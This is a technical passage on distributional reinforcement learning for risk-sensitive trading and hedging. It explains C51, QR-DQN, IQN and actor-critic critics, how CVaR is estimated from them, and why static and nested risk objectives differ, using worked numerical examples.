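An exact update is also infeasible in a large problem, because a network can hold only a limited description of each distribution and learns from one sampled transition at a time. The Wasserstein distance is a poor training loss under these conditions. Suppose a coin shows heads 60% of the time and a network estimates the probability μ of heads from single flips. The distance between the forecast and the flip is 1 − μ for heads and μ for tails. The average, 0.6(1 − μ) + 0.4μ, is smallest at μ = 1, so the network would learn that the coin always shows heads. Practical algorithms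 differ mainly in how they describe the distribution and which loss they use instead.

### C51: fixed outcomes and learned probabilities

Bellemare and colleagues fix a list of possible returns, which they call atoms, and train a network to predict the probability of each. Their agent, C51, is named for its 51 atoms, which lie between −10 and 10. For every action the network produces 51 numbers, and a softmax function turns them into positive probabilities that add up to 1.

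An update begins in the next state, where the agent picks the action with the highest average and takes its probabilities. It multiplies every atom by γ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the atoms on the list, so the agent splits the probability of each one between its two neighbours, and the nearer neighbour gets the larger share. This step is the projection. If Δ is the spacing of the atoms, atom i receives

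$$m_i = \sum_j \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\big|[r+\gamma z_j] - z_i\big|}{\Delta}\right) p_j$$

where z are the atoms, p the next state's probabilities, and the square brackets cut off any value that lies outside the range. The table works through five atoms from −2 to 2 with a reward of 0.5 and γ at 0.9.

| Atom | Probability in the next state | Moves to | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.10 | −1.3 | 30% to −2, 70% to −1 |
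| −1 | 0.20 | −0.4 | 40% to −1, 60% to 0 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 50% to 0, 50% to 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 60% to 1, 40% to 2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.3, cut to 2 | 100% to 2 |

Adding up the shares gives target probabilities m of 0.03, 0.15, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.18. The network adjusts its probabilities q to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ mᵢ log qᵢ, the usual loss for classification. If the network gives every atom a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The minimum loss is 1.43, when q equals the target.

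Anyone who implements C51 for trading should use the projection from the original paper, because the listing printed by Hêche and colleagues swaps the two weights. With the weights swapped, the probability of the atom at 1.4 would be split 40% to 1 and 60% to 2, which would move its average to 1.6. The error would be larger for a shifted atom at 1.1, whose average would become 1.9.

Even the correct projection distorts the distribution. Splitting 1.4 between 1 and 2 preserves the average but adds variance. In the example, the variance is 1.09 instead of 0.97, and each further step back through the episode adds a similar amount. The tails therefore become too wide, and CVaR comes out too low. A finer grid reduces the effect. Cutting off values beyond the grid also distorts the average. The top atom loses 0.3 with a probability of 0.1, which lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.47.

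The projected update still has a firm theoretical basis. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) connects it to the Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities instead of quantiles, and proves convergence for a version that learns from samples.

### QR-DQN: fixed probabilities and learned outcomes

C51 fixes the possible returns and learns their probabilities, so its developer has to know the range of returns in advance. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) removed this requirement in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, gives N outcomes a fixed probability of 1/N each and learns their values. The values that minimize the 1-Wasserstein distance to the return distribution are the quantiles at the midpoints of N equal slices of probability. With five outcomes,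 these are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles.

The network finds them with the quantile loss. For a level τ and an error u, the target minus the estimate, it is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big)$$

where the last term is 1 if the target lies below the estimate and 0 otherwise. A target above the estimate pushes it up with force τ, and a target below pushes it down with force 1 − τ. The two balance when a share τ of the targets lies below the estimate, which is the definition of the quantile. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this loss gives the right answer on average from single samples.

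Suppose the five estimates for an action are −4, −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The agent receives a reward of −1 and draws −1 at random from the next state's estimates, so with γ at 0.9 the target is −1.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is:

| Level | Old estimate | Position of target | Change | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | above | +0.01 | −3.99 |
| 30% | −1 | below | −0.07 | −1.07 |
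| 50% | 0.5 | below | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 1.5 | below | −0.03 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 3 | below | −0.01 | 2.99 |

In practice the agent compares each estimate with every estimate for the next state and averages the changes. The size of the error does not affect the change. A target of −190 would alter only the first row, where the change would be −0.09 instead of +0.01. One extreme price therefore cannot ruin the network's estimates, but it also takes many bad outcomes for the lowest estimate to fall as far as returns do in a real crash.

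Because the push does not fade as the estimate gets close to its target, Dabney and colleagues suspected that the plain loss could hamper a neural network. They also tried a Huber version:

$$\rho^{\kappa}_\tau(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big|\,L_\kappa(u),\qquad L_\kappa(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12u^2 & |u|\le\kappa\\ \kappa\left(|u|-\tfrac12\kappa\right) & |u|>\kappa\end{cases}$$

The loss is quadratic for errors smaller than the threshold κ and linear for larger ones. Many later papers also divide the loss by κ, which changes its scale but not the position of its minimum.

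The Huber version does not find exact quantiles. When all errors are smaller than the threshold κ, the loss is minimized at an expectile, a lopsided average that lies closer to the mean. For trade B, the lowest of ten quantiles should be −20. A threshold of 1 gives −19.5, which is close enough, but a threshold larger than every error gives −12.5. A developer can cause this error by accident by changing units. If the P&L is in thousands, the loss of 20 becomes 0.02, every error is below 1, and the learned tail greatly understates the possible loss.

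Most implementations set the threshold κ to 1 regardless of the reward scale. In *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment*, Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues (2024) instead derive κ from the training data. They treat the predicted and target quantiles as noisy and set κ to the difference between the two noise levels. Their full loss replaces the Huber formula with the average absolute value of u after noise of this size is added, minus a constant. In a simulated hedging task, the best fixed threshold was about 2, a value specific to that task's units, and their estimate settled near it without a search. The agent also learned faster, but its performance declined late in training, so they recommend stopping early.

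Dabney and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy and exact updates, the Bellman update followed by the quantile projection still shrinks the largest quantile error by the factor γ. They checked the learned distributions in a small maze where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. With 32 quantiles and 10,000 episodes, the estimate for the starting position approached the distribution from 1,000 simulated runs.

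The loss trains each quantile separately and does not keep them in order, so the network may estimate the 10% quantile at −8 and the 20% quantile at −11. Such crossings have little effect on the average, but they matter when estimating risk from the tail.

### IQN: a quantile at any level

QR-DQN fixes its quantile levels before training. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) makes the level an input instead. Its network, IQN, takes a state and a number τ between 0 and 1 and estimates the τ-quantile of the return for every action. IQN expands τ into 64 cosines of different frequencies, passes them through a small layer, and multiplies the result by the features of the state, so the network must combine the level with the state.

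At each training step, the agent draws random quantile levels for the current state and for the next state, then applies the quantile Huber loss to every pair. In tests on six Atari games, eight levels for each state gave most of the long-run benefit. The gas-trading agents of Hêche and colleagues draw 64 levels for the current state and 32 for the next.

Accuracy now depends on the size of the network and the amount of training, not on a fixed number of quantiles. However, the far tail gets little training. If eight levels are drawn at random, there is an 82% chance that none falls below 2.5%, the level in the Basel rules for banks. With 64 levels, the chance is still 20%. The network's output at τ = 0.1% is therefore largely an extrapolation from more ordinary outcomes.

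### Critics for continuous actions

C51, QR-DQN and IQN compare all available actions and pick one, which suits a choice between long, short and flat. A hedger who can buy any amount has infinitely many actions, too many for these methods to compare. The usual solution is an actor-critic method, which uses two networks. The actor outputs an action, and the critic predicts the return distribution for that action. Training adjusts the actor based on how the critic's predicted distribution would change if the action were slightly larger or smaller.

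In *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients*, Barth-Maron, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) built D4PG, a method for controlling simulated robots. Its critic represents the distribution of returns as C51 does, with 51 atoms in all tasks but one, and its actor is trained to raise the mean of that distribution. In preliminary tests, a critic that used a mixture of Gaussians instead performed worse and was more sensitive to its settings.

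Cao and colleagues made two changes for hedging and called the result D4PG-QR. They replaced the atoms with quantiles, and they trained the actor on a risk measure f of the predicted distribution instead of its average:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a f\big(Z(s,a)\big)\Big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the actor's parameters. The first factor describes how they change the action, and the second describes how the action changes the risk score. Suppose the critic has ten quantiles. A larger hedge would raise the lowest by 6 per unit and the next by 2, while its cost would lower each of the other eight by 1. The average would not change, so a risk-neutral actor would not change the hedge. CVaR at 20% would rise by 4 per unit, so an actor that maximizes CVaR would hedge more.

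D4PG-QR trains both networks on simulated steps, which it stores in a large table, the replay buffer, and samples at random. For each sampled step, it combines the reward with the next state's quantiles, updates the critic using the quantile Huber loss, and then moves the actor along the gradient above. Reusing old steps reduces the simulation needed, and random sampling prevents long runs of similar market days from dominating an update.

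Soft actor-critic methods differ in that they reward the agent for keeping its choices random, which helps it to explore. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) sets out the distributional version that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2020:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma\big[Z(s',a') - \eta\log\pi(a'|s')\big]$$

The η term, which is the bonus for randomness, becomes part of the learned return, so a CVaR computed from this critic is not purely an amount of money. A developer with a risk limit in euros needs a separate critic without the bonus, or an η close to zero. The method also trains two critics and uses the lower of their values at each quantile. This counters the tendency to favor actions whose values are overestimated, but it also makes the predicted returns in the lower tail lower than either critic alone would.

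Other methods model the return as a normal distribution, so the critic outputs only a mean and a standard deviation. These methods don't require choosing a range or a number of quantiles. According to *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023), the gradient for the standard deviation contains the squared error and can explode when that error is large, so the method limits how far a target may lie from the estimate. *FastDSAC* (2026) uses this kind of critic to control humanoid robots and updates the mean in smaller steps where the predicted variance is high.

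These steps stabilise training, but in a market they slow learning in turbulent states and treat a crash beyond the limit as a smaller one. The normal distribution also fits positions like trade B poorly. With B's mean and standard deviation, it understates the loss at 10%, giving a CVaR of −11.4 instead of −20, and overstates it at 50%, giving −4.7 instead of −2.2.

Recent work on skewed outcomes tends to go back to estimating quantiles. *Every minute counts* (2026) controls the output of a wind farm whose revenue depends on the price of deviating from a schedule. It combines a soft actor-critic with a quantile critic to capture skewed and heavy-tailed returns, and trains the actor on CVaR. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) also uses a quantile critic, but changes the objective so that the risk measure applies to an episode's total outcome.

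A developer may also want to adjust an agent's caution after training. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) makes the risk level an input, so one agent learns policies for many levels at once.

### Reading CVaR from a critic

With N quantiles, CVaR is the average of the lowest αN. With 200 quantiles and α at 2.5%, these are the lowest five. One should sort the outputs before averaging, because the average of the first five is too high if the sixth is lower than any of them. If αN is not a whole number, the last quantile included gets a fractional weight.

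An IQN agent draws levels between 0 and α instead of using a list, then uses the network to estimate the quantiles at those levels and averages them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that other risk measures only require a different choice of quantiles and weights. For example, for the dual power measure with q = 2, the agent draws two levels between 0 and 1 and uses the lower one.

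Which end of the distribution a risk-averse agent should sample from depends on whether high values are good or bad. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its IQN critic on costs, where high values are bad, so it samples quantile levels from the upper end. An agent that sampled from the lower end of a cost distribution would judge each action by its lowest-cost outcomes.

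C51 requires more care, because the worst share α usually ends in the middle of an atom's probability. If k is the atom at which the cumulative probability reaches α, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac1\alpha\left[\sum_{i<k} p_i z_i + \Big(\alpha-\sum_{i<k}p_i\Big) z_k\right]$$

In the five-atom example, the target probabilities are 0.03 at −2 and 0.15 at −1. The worst 10% consists of the first atom and 0.07 of the second, so CVaR is (−0.06 − 0.07) / 0.10 = −1.3. The formula of Hêche and colleagues includes the full probability of the boundary atom, here −1, but still divides by α, so it gives −2.1, which is below the lowest atom. At α = 60%, the boundary atom is 1, and the formula errs upward, giving +0.18 instead of −0.18. The size of the error differs between actions, so it can change which trade looks safest.

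| Critic | Fixed range | Crossing quantiles | Tail accuracy | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | Yes | No | Depends on range and spacing | Only with an actor, as in D4PG |
| QR-DQN | No | Possible | Depends on the number of quantiles below α | No |
| IQN | No | Possible | Any level, but little training in the far tail | No |
| D4PG-QR | No | Possible | As for QR-DQN | Yes |
| Soft actor-critic with quantiles | No | Possible | As for QR-DQN or IQN, with the bonus included | Yes |
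| Soft actor-critic with a normal distribution | No | No | Misses skew and heavy tails | Yes |

A quantile critic with an actor is the natural starting point for a hedger with a CVaR limit. Even if the critic estimates each action's CVaR accurately, choosing the action with the best CVaR at every step can raise the risk of the whole episode.

### Faults that distort the tail

A range that is too narrow makes dangerous trades look safer than they are. If the lowest atom is −10, the critic records trade B's loss of 20 as a loss of 10. CVaR at 10% is then −10 instead of −20, and the average rises from 1 to 2, so even a risk-neutral agent would now prefer B to A. The range of ±10 from the Atari experiments would not suit the gas-trading task, where an agent with ten contracts can lose about 30 in rescaled reward in a single day if the price falls suddenly. A very wide range loses precision, because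 51 atoms between −100 and 100 are 4 apart, which is more than most differences between the two trades.

Using too few quantiles also understates tail losses. Each quantile represents a slice of the distribution by its median, but in a heavy tail the average of the lowest slice is well below its median. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for heavy-tailed price changes, the CVaR at 2.5% is −5.04. A perfectly trained critic would estimate it as −3.18 with 20 quantiles, −4.18 with 40, and −4.73 with 200.

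| Fault | Effect on CVaR | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest atom not low enough | Too optimistic | Probability piles up on the lowest atom |
| Atoms too far apart | Too pessimistic | The spread shrinks when the developer adds atoms |
| Boundary atom counted whole | Either direction | CVaR can fall below the lowest atom |
| Huber threshold too large for the reward scale | Too optimistic | A change of units alters the shape of the distribution |
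| Too few quantiles below α | Too optimistic in heavy tails | CVaR keeps falling as the developer adds quantiles |
| Unsorted quantiles | Too optimistic | CVaR changes after sorting |
| Normal distribution for skewed returns | Either direction | Extreme losses occur more often than predicted |

The developer can catch most of these faults by checking how often returns fall below each learned quantile. In a simulator, the developer runs many continuations from the same state, and about 5% should end below the 5% quantile. Historical data offer only one continuation per state, so the developer has to pool the counts across many states, which can hide errors that cancel out. The check is also weak in the far tail. In 1,000 independent episodes, about 25 should end below the 2.5% quantile, and chance alone moves that number by about 5 in either direction. Counting doesn't measure how far those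 returns fall below the quantile, so the developer must also compare their average with the CVaR that the critic predicted.

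## Why avoiding risk at each step can raise the risk of the whole plan

A risk-averse agent usually learns the return distribution of each action, then in every state picks the action whose distribution has the best CVaR. This per-state rule requires only a small change to QR-DQN or IQN. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) traces the rule to Dabney and colleagues' paper introducing IQN.

### A two-day example

Suppose a position gains or loses 10 on day one with equal probability. On day two the agent can hold cash or make a trade that gains 6 or loses 2, also with equal probability. At α = 50% the trade has a CVaR of −2 and cash has a CVaR of 0, so an agent following the per-state rule always holds cash. Its total P&L is 10 or −10, with a mean of 0 and a CVaR of −10. If the agent always trades, the total is −12, −4, 8 or 16, with a mean of 2 and a CVaR of −8. Avoiding the day-two risk therefore lowers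 the mean and worsens the CVaR of the whole plan.

The per-state rule goes wrong because it doesn't account for what the agent has already won or lost. After a loss of 10, both possible totals from trading, −12 and −4, are in the worst half of all outcomes. Only their average matters for CVaR, and the trade raises that average by 2. After a gain of 10, neither possible total is in the worst half, so the day-two decision doesn't affect CVaR.

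| Decision on day two | Mean of the total | CVaR at 50% | CVaR at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold cash | 0 | −10 | −3.3 |
| Always trade | 2 | −8 | −2.7 |
| Trade only after a loss | 1 | −8 | −2.0 |
| Trade only after a gain | 1 | −10 | −4.0 |

At α = 75% the trade's own CVaR is 0.67, so the per-state rule always trades, whereas the best policy trades only after a loss. That policy requires the enlarged state, because only the P&L so far shows whether day one ended in a gain or a loss. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), most policy gradient methods for CVaR still search only among policies that depend on the current state alone.

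There is a limit to the extra risk the agent takes after a loss. Once the threshold b in the second formula for CVaR is fixed, the agent minimises its average shortfall below b. Spreading out the final P&L without raising its mean can never reduce that shortfall. So on the last day, the agent can never reduce its shortfall by making a trade that loses money on average instead of holding cash.

### Static and nested objectives

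A static objective applies the risk measure once, to the total outcome of the whole period. A nested objective applies it again at every step, to the reward plus the score of the next state:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{static:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2R_2+\dots\big)\\ \text{nested:}\quad & \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R_0+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_1+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R_2+\dots))\big)\end{aligned}$$

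Each inner CVaR in the nested objective uses what the agent will know at that date. In the two-day example with α at 50%, always holding cash has a nested CVaR of −10 and always trading has one of −12. Cash is therefore better under the nested objective, while the trade is better under the static one.

A risk measure is time consistent if a plan that will score at least as well as another tomorrow, whatever happens today, also scores at least as well today. Static CVaR violates this condition. In one example, after a gain on day one, holding cash gives a total of 10, while trading has a CVaR of 8. After a loss, cash scores −10 and trading scores −12. Cash scores better on day two in both cases, but trading scores better on day one. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) cites published counterexamples for VaR as well.

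The entropic utility does not have this problem. If s₁ is the state on the next day, averaging in two stages gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\mid s_1\big]\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\lambda U_\lambda(X\mid s_1)}\Big]$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by −λ shows that today's score is the entropic utility of tomorrow's score, so the static and nested objectives are the same. The P&L so far doesn't affect the decision, because it adds the same amount to every action's score. With λ at 0.1, the trade on day two is worth 1.22 after either a gain or a loss, and always trading raises the score of the total by the same 1.22, from −4.34 to −3.12. Above a λ of about 0.30, the agent prefers cash on day two, and cash also gives the better total score.

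This holds when λ stays constant. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves only weaker, one-sided forms of consistency when λ rises or falls over time. If the agent discounts rewards, it must multiply λ by the discount factor at each step to keep the static and nested scores equal.

### Why only the entropic family qualifies

Kupper and Schachermayer proved that no other risk measure has this property under the following conditions:

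- The measure is monotone and cash-invariant, and it gives a sure outcome of zero a score of zero.
- The score at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final outcome.
- Any possible loss, however unlikely, makes the score of an otherwise riskless position negative.
- New randomness arrives at every date, in a form rich enough to produce any distribution.

Under these conditions, the time-consistent measures are exactly the entropic utilities, with the mean and the worst case as limits. The family formally includes negative λ, which describes a risk-seeking investor. Of these measures, only the mean and the worst case are coherent. A developer who wants a coherent measure between those two, such as CVaR at 10%, must therefore give up time consistency or one of the conditions.

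The original proof used infinitely many dates. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) show in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two periods are enough, so the result also applies to short trading episodes.

Beiglböck and colleagues also examine the second condition, which they consider strong because it ignores when investors learn the outcome. Suppose an investor loses 10 if two coin flips both come up tails. At α = 50%, the static CVaR is −5, and so is the nested CVaR if the investor sees both flips at once. If the investor sees one flip per day, the score after a first tail is −10, which makes the nested CVaR at the start −10 too, even though the final distribution is the same. If the score may depend on when information arrives, many more measures are time consistent, including nested CVaR. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that, under a mild continuity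 condition, these measures are exactly the ones built by nesting one-step measures that depend only on the distribution of the next day's score.

### Trading more often makes the nested score worse

That dependence on timing is awkward for a hedger. Suppose the hedging error over a month is the sum of N independent steps with a mean of zero, and its total standard deviation is σ however often the hedger trades. Each step then has a standard deviation of σ/√N. Let c be the CVaR of one step rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, which is a negative number. Because the steps are independent, the score of the remaining steps is the same in every state, so it simply adds to the score of the current one:

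$$\text{nested CVaR}=N\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\,c=\sqrt N\,\sigma\,c$$

The static CVaR depends only on the total, which approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation σ as N grows, so the CVaR approaches a fixed value. Cherrat and colleagues give this derivation as their reason for choosing the static objective. The table shows the results for normally distributed steps, with σ at 1 and α at 10%.

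| Steps in the month | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.75 | −1.75 |
| 4 | −1.75 | −3.5 |
| 25 | −1.75 | −8.8 |
| 100 | −1.75 | −17.5 |

A desk that moves from weekly to daily hedging would multiply its nested loss by about 2.2, even if the risk of the month's P&L stayed the same. It could compensate by raising α. For 100 steps, an α of about 91% at each step brings the nested score back to −1.75, but that level is specific to this example and changes with trading frequency. By contrast, the entropic utility of the total is −λσ²/2 for any number of normally distributed steps.

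Nesting can also give enormous weight to unlikely events. At α = 10%, a worst branch with a 10% probability is treated as certain. After three such branches, an outcome with a probability of 0.1% determines the whole score. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) constructs a case in which an agent using nested CVaR at 10% accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

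The nested score can be less pessimistic than the static one. Suppose a bet pays 1 only if two fair coins, flipped a day apart, both come up heads. At α = 60%, the static CVaR is 0 because the bet pays nothing in 75% of cases, while the nested CVaR is 0.03.

### The case for the nested objective

Despite these drawbacks, a nested objective may suit a trader whose manager ignores earlier results and applies the same limit each day. A further loss of 2 then matters as much after a loss of 10 as after a gain of 10, so holding cash on day two is the right choice. The static plan requires commitment, because an agent that lost 10 on day one and then recalculated CVaR for the remaining day would abandon the trade it had planned, and a new manager might do the same.

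A nested objective also permits ordinary dynamic programming. The score of an action satisfies

$$D(s,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(R+\gamma\max_{a'}D(s',a')\Big)$$

Each update shrinks the error by the factor γ, and the best policy depends only on the market and the position. The agent needs to store only one number per state and action, not a return distribution. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) extends this approach to problems where costs have no upper limit.

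With a nested risk measure, the trader loses a score with a plain meaning. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) describes static measures as often easier to interpret, and a limit such as "the worst 5% of months may lose two million on average" is a static objective. For a desk with such a limit, nesting worsens performance, by 8.4% in a hedging experiment by Cherrat and colleagues.

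### The per-state rule can miss both objectives

The per-state rule maximises the nested objective in the two-day example, but *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proves that in general it maximises neither the nested objective nor the objective for the whole plan. Two of the paper's counterexamples use the same lottery, which pays 1 unless two coin flips both fail. Suppose the coins are fair, α is 40%, and the agent can take a sure 0.05 instead.

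If the agent chooses before the first flip, it faces the whole lottery, which pays 0 with a probability of 25% and has a CVaR of 0.375. The per-state rule takes the lottery, but this misses the nested optimum, because the lottery has a nested score of 0 and the sure amount scores 0.05. If the agent chooses only after a first flip has failed, the remaining flip has a CVaR of 0, so the per-state rule takes the sure amount. The total then has a CVaR of 0.05, below the static optimum of 0.375 that the agent would achieve by always continuing.

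The two differ because the rule applies CVaR to the full distribution of future returns, while the nested objective applies it to the next state's score. Over several decisions, the rule evaluates each action with a static CVaR, but the later choices do not optimize the same total return.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, reached the same conclusion about the static objective with a more extreme example. An agent chooses twice between a sure loss of 5 and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 10. At α = 10%, the per-state rule takes the sure loss both times and ends at −10. Gambling twice has a 1% chance of ending at −20, an 18% chance of ending at 90 and an 81% chance of ending at 200, so its CVaR is (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90) / 0.10 = 79. The paper prints 7.9, but either figure is far better than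 the per-state rule's −10.

The rule can be interpreted as an equilibrium between the agent's successive selves, in which each self picks its best action by its own criterion, knowing that later selves will do the same. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) traces this idea to Strotz and describes it as a widely accepted answer to time inconsistency. In the talk *What Distributional Reinforcement Learning is Learning?*, Pun says that quantile-based agents approximately reach such an equilibrium. The result concerns risk measures from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people gamble, and Pun argues that an equilibrium can sometimes be more desirable than commitment to the original plan. In the two-day example, however, the equilibrium is to hold cash, so a desk with a limit on total P&L would still end up with the worse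 policy.

### Lim and Malik's changed rule

Lim and Malik keep the distributional critic but change how the agent chooses. At the start the agent picks the action with the best CVaR and records the α-quantile of its return as a threshold s. After each reward r it updates the threshold to (s − r)/γ, which is the return it still needs to reach the original quantile. From then on it picks the action with the smallest average shortfall below the threshold:

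$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\max(s-Z(x,a'),\,0)\big]$$

Here x is the current state. During training, the agent uses the same criterion to select the next action in the distributional Bellman update, and it stores the threshold with every transition in the replay buffer.

In the two-day example at α = 50%, an agent that expects to always trade starts with a threshold of −4. After a loss of 10, the threshold becomes 6. Holding cash would fall short of it by 6, while trading would fall short by 0 or 8, an average of 4. The agent therefore trades. After a gain, the threshold is −14, and neither choice can fall short of it.

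Lim and Malik assume that static CVaR has a unique optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Under a further condition on the thresholds, they show that the changed update leaves that policy's correct return distributions unchanged. They do not prove that training reaches those distributions from other starting estimates, and the two-day example shows how it can fail to. An agent that expects to hold cash starts with a threshold of −10, which becomes 0 after a loss. Cash meets this threshold exactly and the trade falls short of it by 1 on average, so the agent keeps holding cash, with a CVaR of −10.

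A second limitation is that a critic storing one return distribution per state and action cannot represent all the possible distributions when the best policy depends on past P&L. The same action in the same state can then lead to different distributions, because later decisions vary with past P&L. On simple problems with known solutions, Lim and Malik nevertheless observed that their method converged, in some cases to policies that depend on past rewards.

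Lim and Malik first tested their method on a task with three decisions in a row. Each decision offers a normally distributed reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, or a safer one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The discount factor is 0.9. At α = 75%, always taking the riskier reward gives a CVaR of 2.04. The per-state rule takes the safer reward in the last state, where it looks better on its own, and then in the two earlier states, for a CVaR of 1.90. They report that the safer reward is best for the whole task only below an α of about 62%, but looks best in the last state up to about 83%. Their method outperformed the per-state rule at every α they tested, from 50% to 90%.

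In the market experiment, the agent held an option to sell a share at its starting price at any time within 100 trading days. Each day it either waited or exercised the option, which paid the amount by which the share had fallen. Lim and Malik fitted a standard random-walk model to the 2005 to 2015 prices of ten large stocks from the Dow Jones index, and trained on price paths simulated from the model. For each method, stock and CVaR level they trained three policies, and tested each on 1,000 simulated episodes and on ten real episodes from 2016 to 2019.

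Averaged over stocks and policies, the changed rule had the best CVaR on both simulated and real prices. Its advantage was largest at small α, where a risk-neutral agent did badly. The scores were small, up to roughly 5% of the starting share price in the simulations and 3% on real data. The test on real prices is weak evidence because ten episodes per stock leave only two in the worst 20%, and large US stocks tend to fall together. It also provides little evidence about large losses, because the agent already owns the option and its payoff cannot be negative. A better CVaR here means fewer episodes with little or no gain.

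Lim and Malik also trained agents on the Atari game Asterix for 30 million steps with α at 25%. They used three random seeds and 100 test episodes for each. The changed rule produced more concentrated scores and a better CVaR overall. The per-state rule did worse than the risk-neutral agent on both the mean and CVaR, so it can also fail outside purpose-built examples.

### Carrying a risk level instead of P&L

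The enlarged state is hard to cover because the P&L so far can take any value. One alternative is to track the current tail level α, which always lies between 0 and 1. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) explains that an agent following the static optimum behaves as if its α changed over time. In the two-day example, α rises from 50% to 100% after a loss, because every remaining outcome then belongs to the worst half.

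Chow and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea in 2015, and many later methods adopted it. It starts from an exact formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(X\mid s)$$

Here p is the probability of each next state, and ζ is a set of pessimistic probabilities, each at most p/α. The tail level in state s becomes αζₛ/pₛ. The algorithm finds the best policy by picking the best action separately for every state and tail level, and then minimising over ζ.

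Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that this last step can fail, however finely the developer divides the range of tail levels. In their counterexample, α is 50% and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state always pays 10. In the first, the agent can take 0 or accept a gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of gaining 100. Taking 0 gives a total CVaR of 0 and gambling gives −14, so the true optimum is 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

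The error comes from the order of the choices. A real agent must fix its action in the first state, and the pessimistic probabilities then depend on that action. The algorithm instead makes the action depend on the probabilities. It settles on a probability of 0.6 for the first state, where the tail level is also 60%. At that level the gamble and the sure 0 have the same score, so the algorithm may well return the gamble, whose true score is −14.

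Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition does work for VaR, where both steps are maximisations and can be done in either order. For the entropic value at risk, a published decomposition fails even when the policy is fixed. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, found a decision problem in which no single policy based on the state and the tail level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each target level instead of one for all. Hau and colleagues' objection does not apply to methods that include the accumulated reward in the state.

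## Methods that control the risk of the whole trading period

An agent can maximise the CVaR of a whole trading period one decision at a time if its developer first fixes a threshold b for the total P&L. The method rests on the threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X^\pi)=\max_{b}\Big\{b-\frac1\alpha\,\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b-X^\pi,0)\big]\Big\}$$

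Here X^π is the total P&L under policy π. For a given threshold b, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall below b, and because this is an ordinary average, the standard Bellman equation applies. The developer then compares thresholds. The choices of policy and threshold both maximise the same score, so their order doesn't matter, unlike in the tail-level method of Chow and colleagues.

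### The two-day example solved

In the two-day example with b = −4, the agent trades after a loss, as it does under Lim and Malik's changed rule, because the average shortfall is 4 with the trade and 6 with cash. After a gain, neither choice can produce a shortfall. The average shortfall over both cases is 2, so at α = 50% the score is −4 − 2/0.5 = −8, which is the best CVaR any policy can reach.

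| Threshold b | After a loss | After a gain | Average shortfall | Score at α = 50% | Score at α = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | cash | either | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| −4 | trade | either | 2 | −8 | −6.7 |
| 8 | trade | either | 8 | −8 | −2.7 |
| 10 | trade | cash | 9 | −8 | −2.0 |
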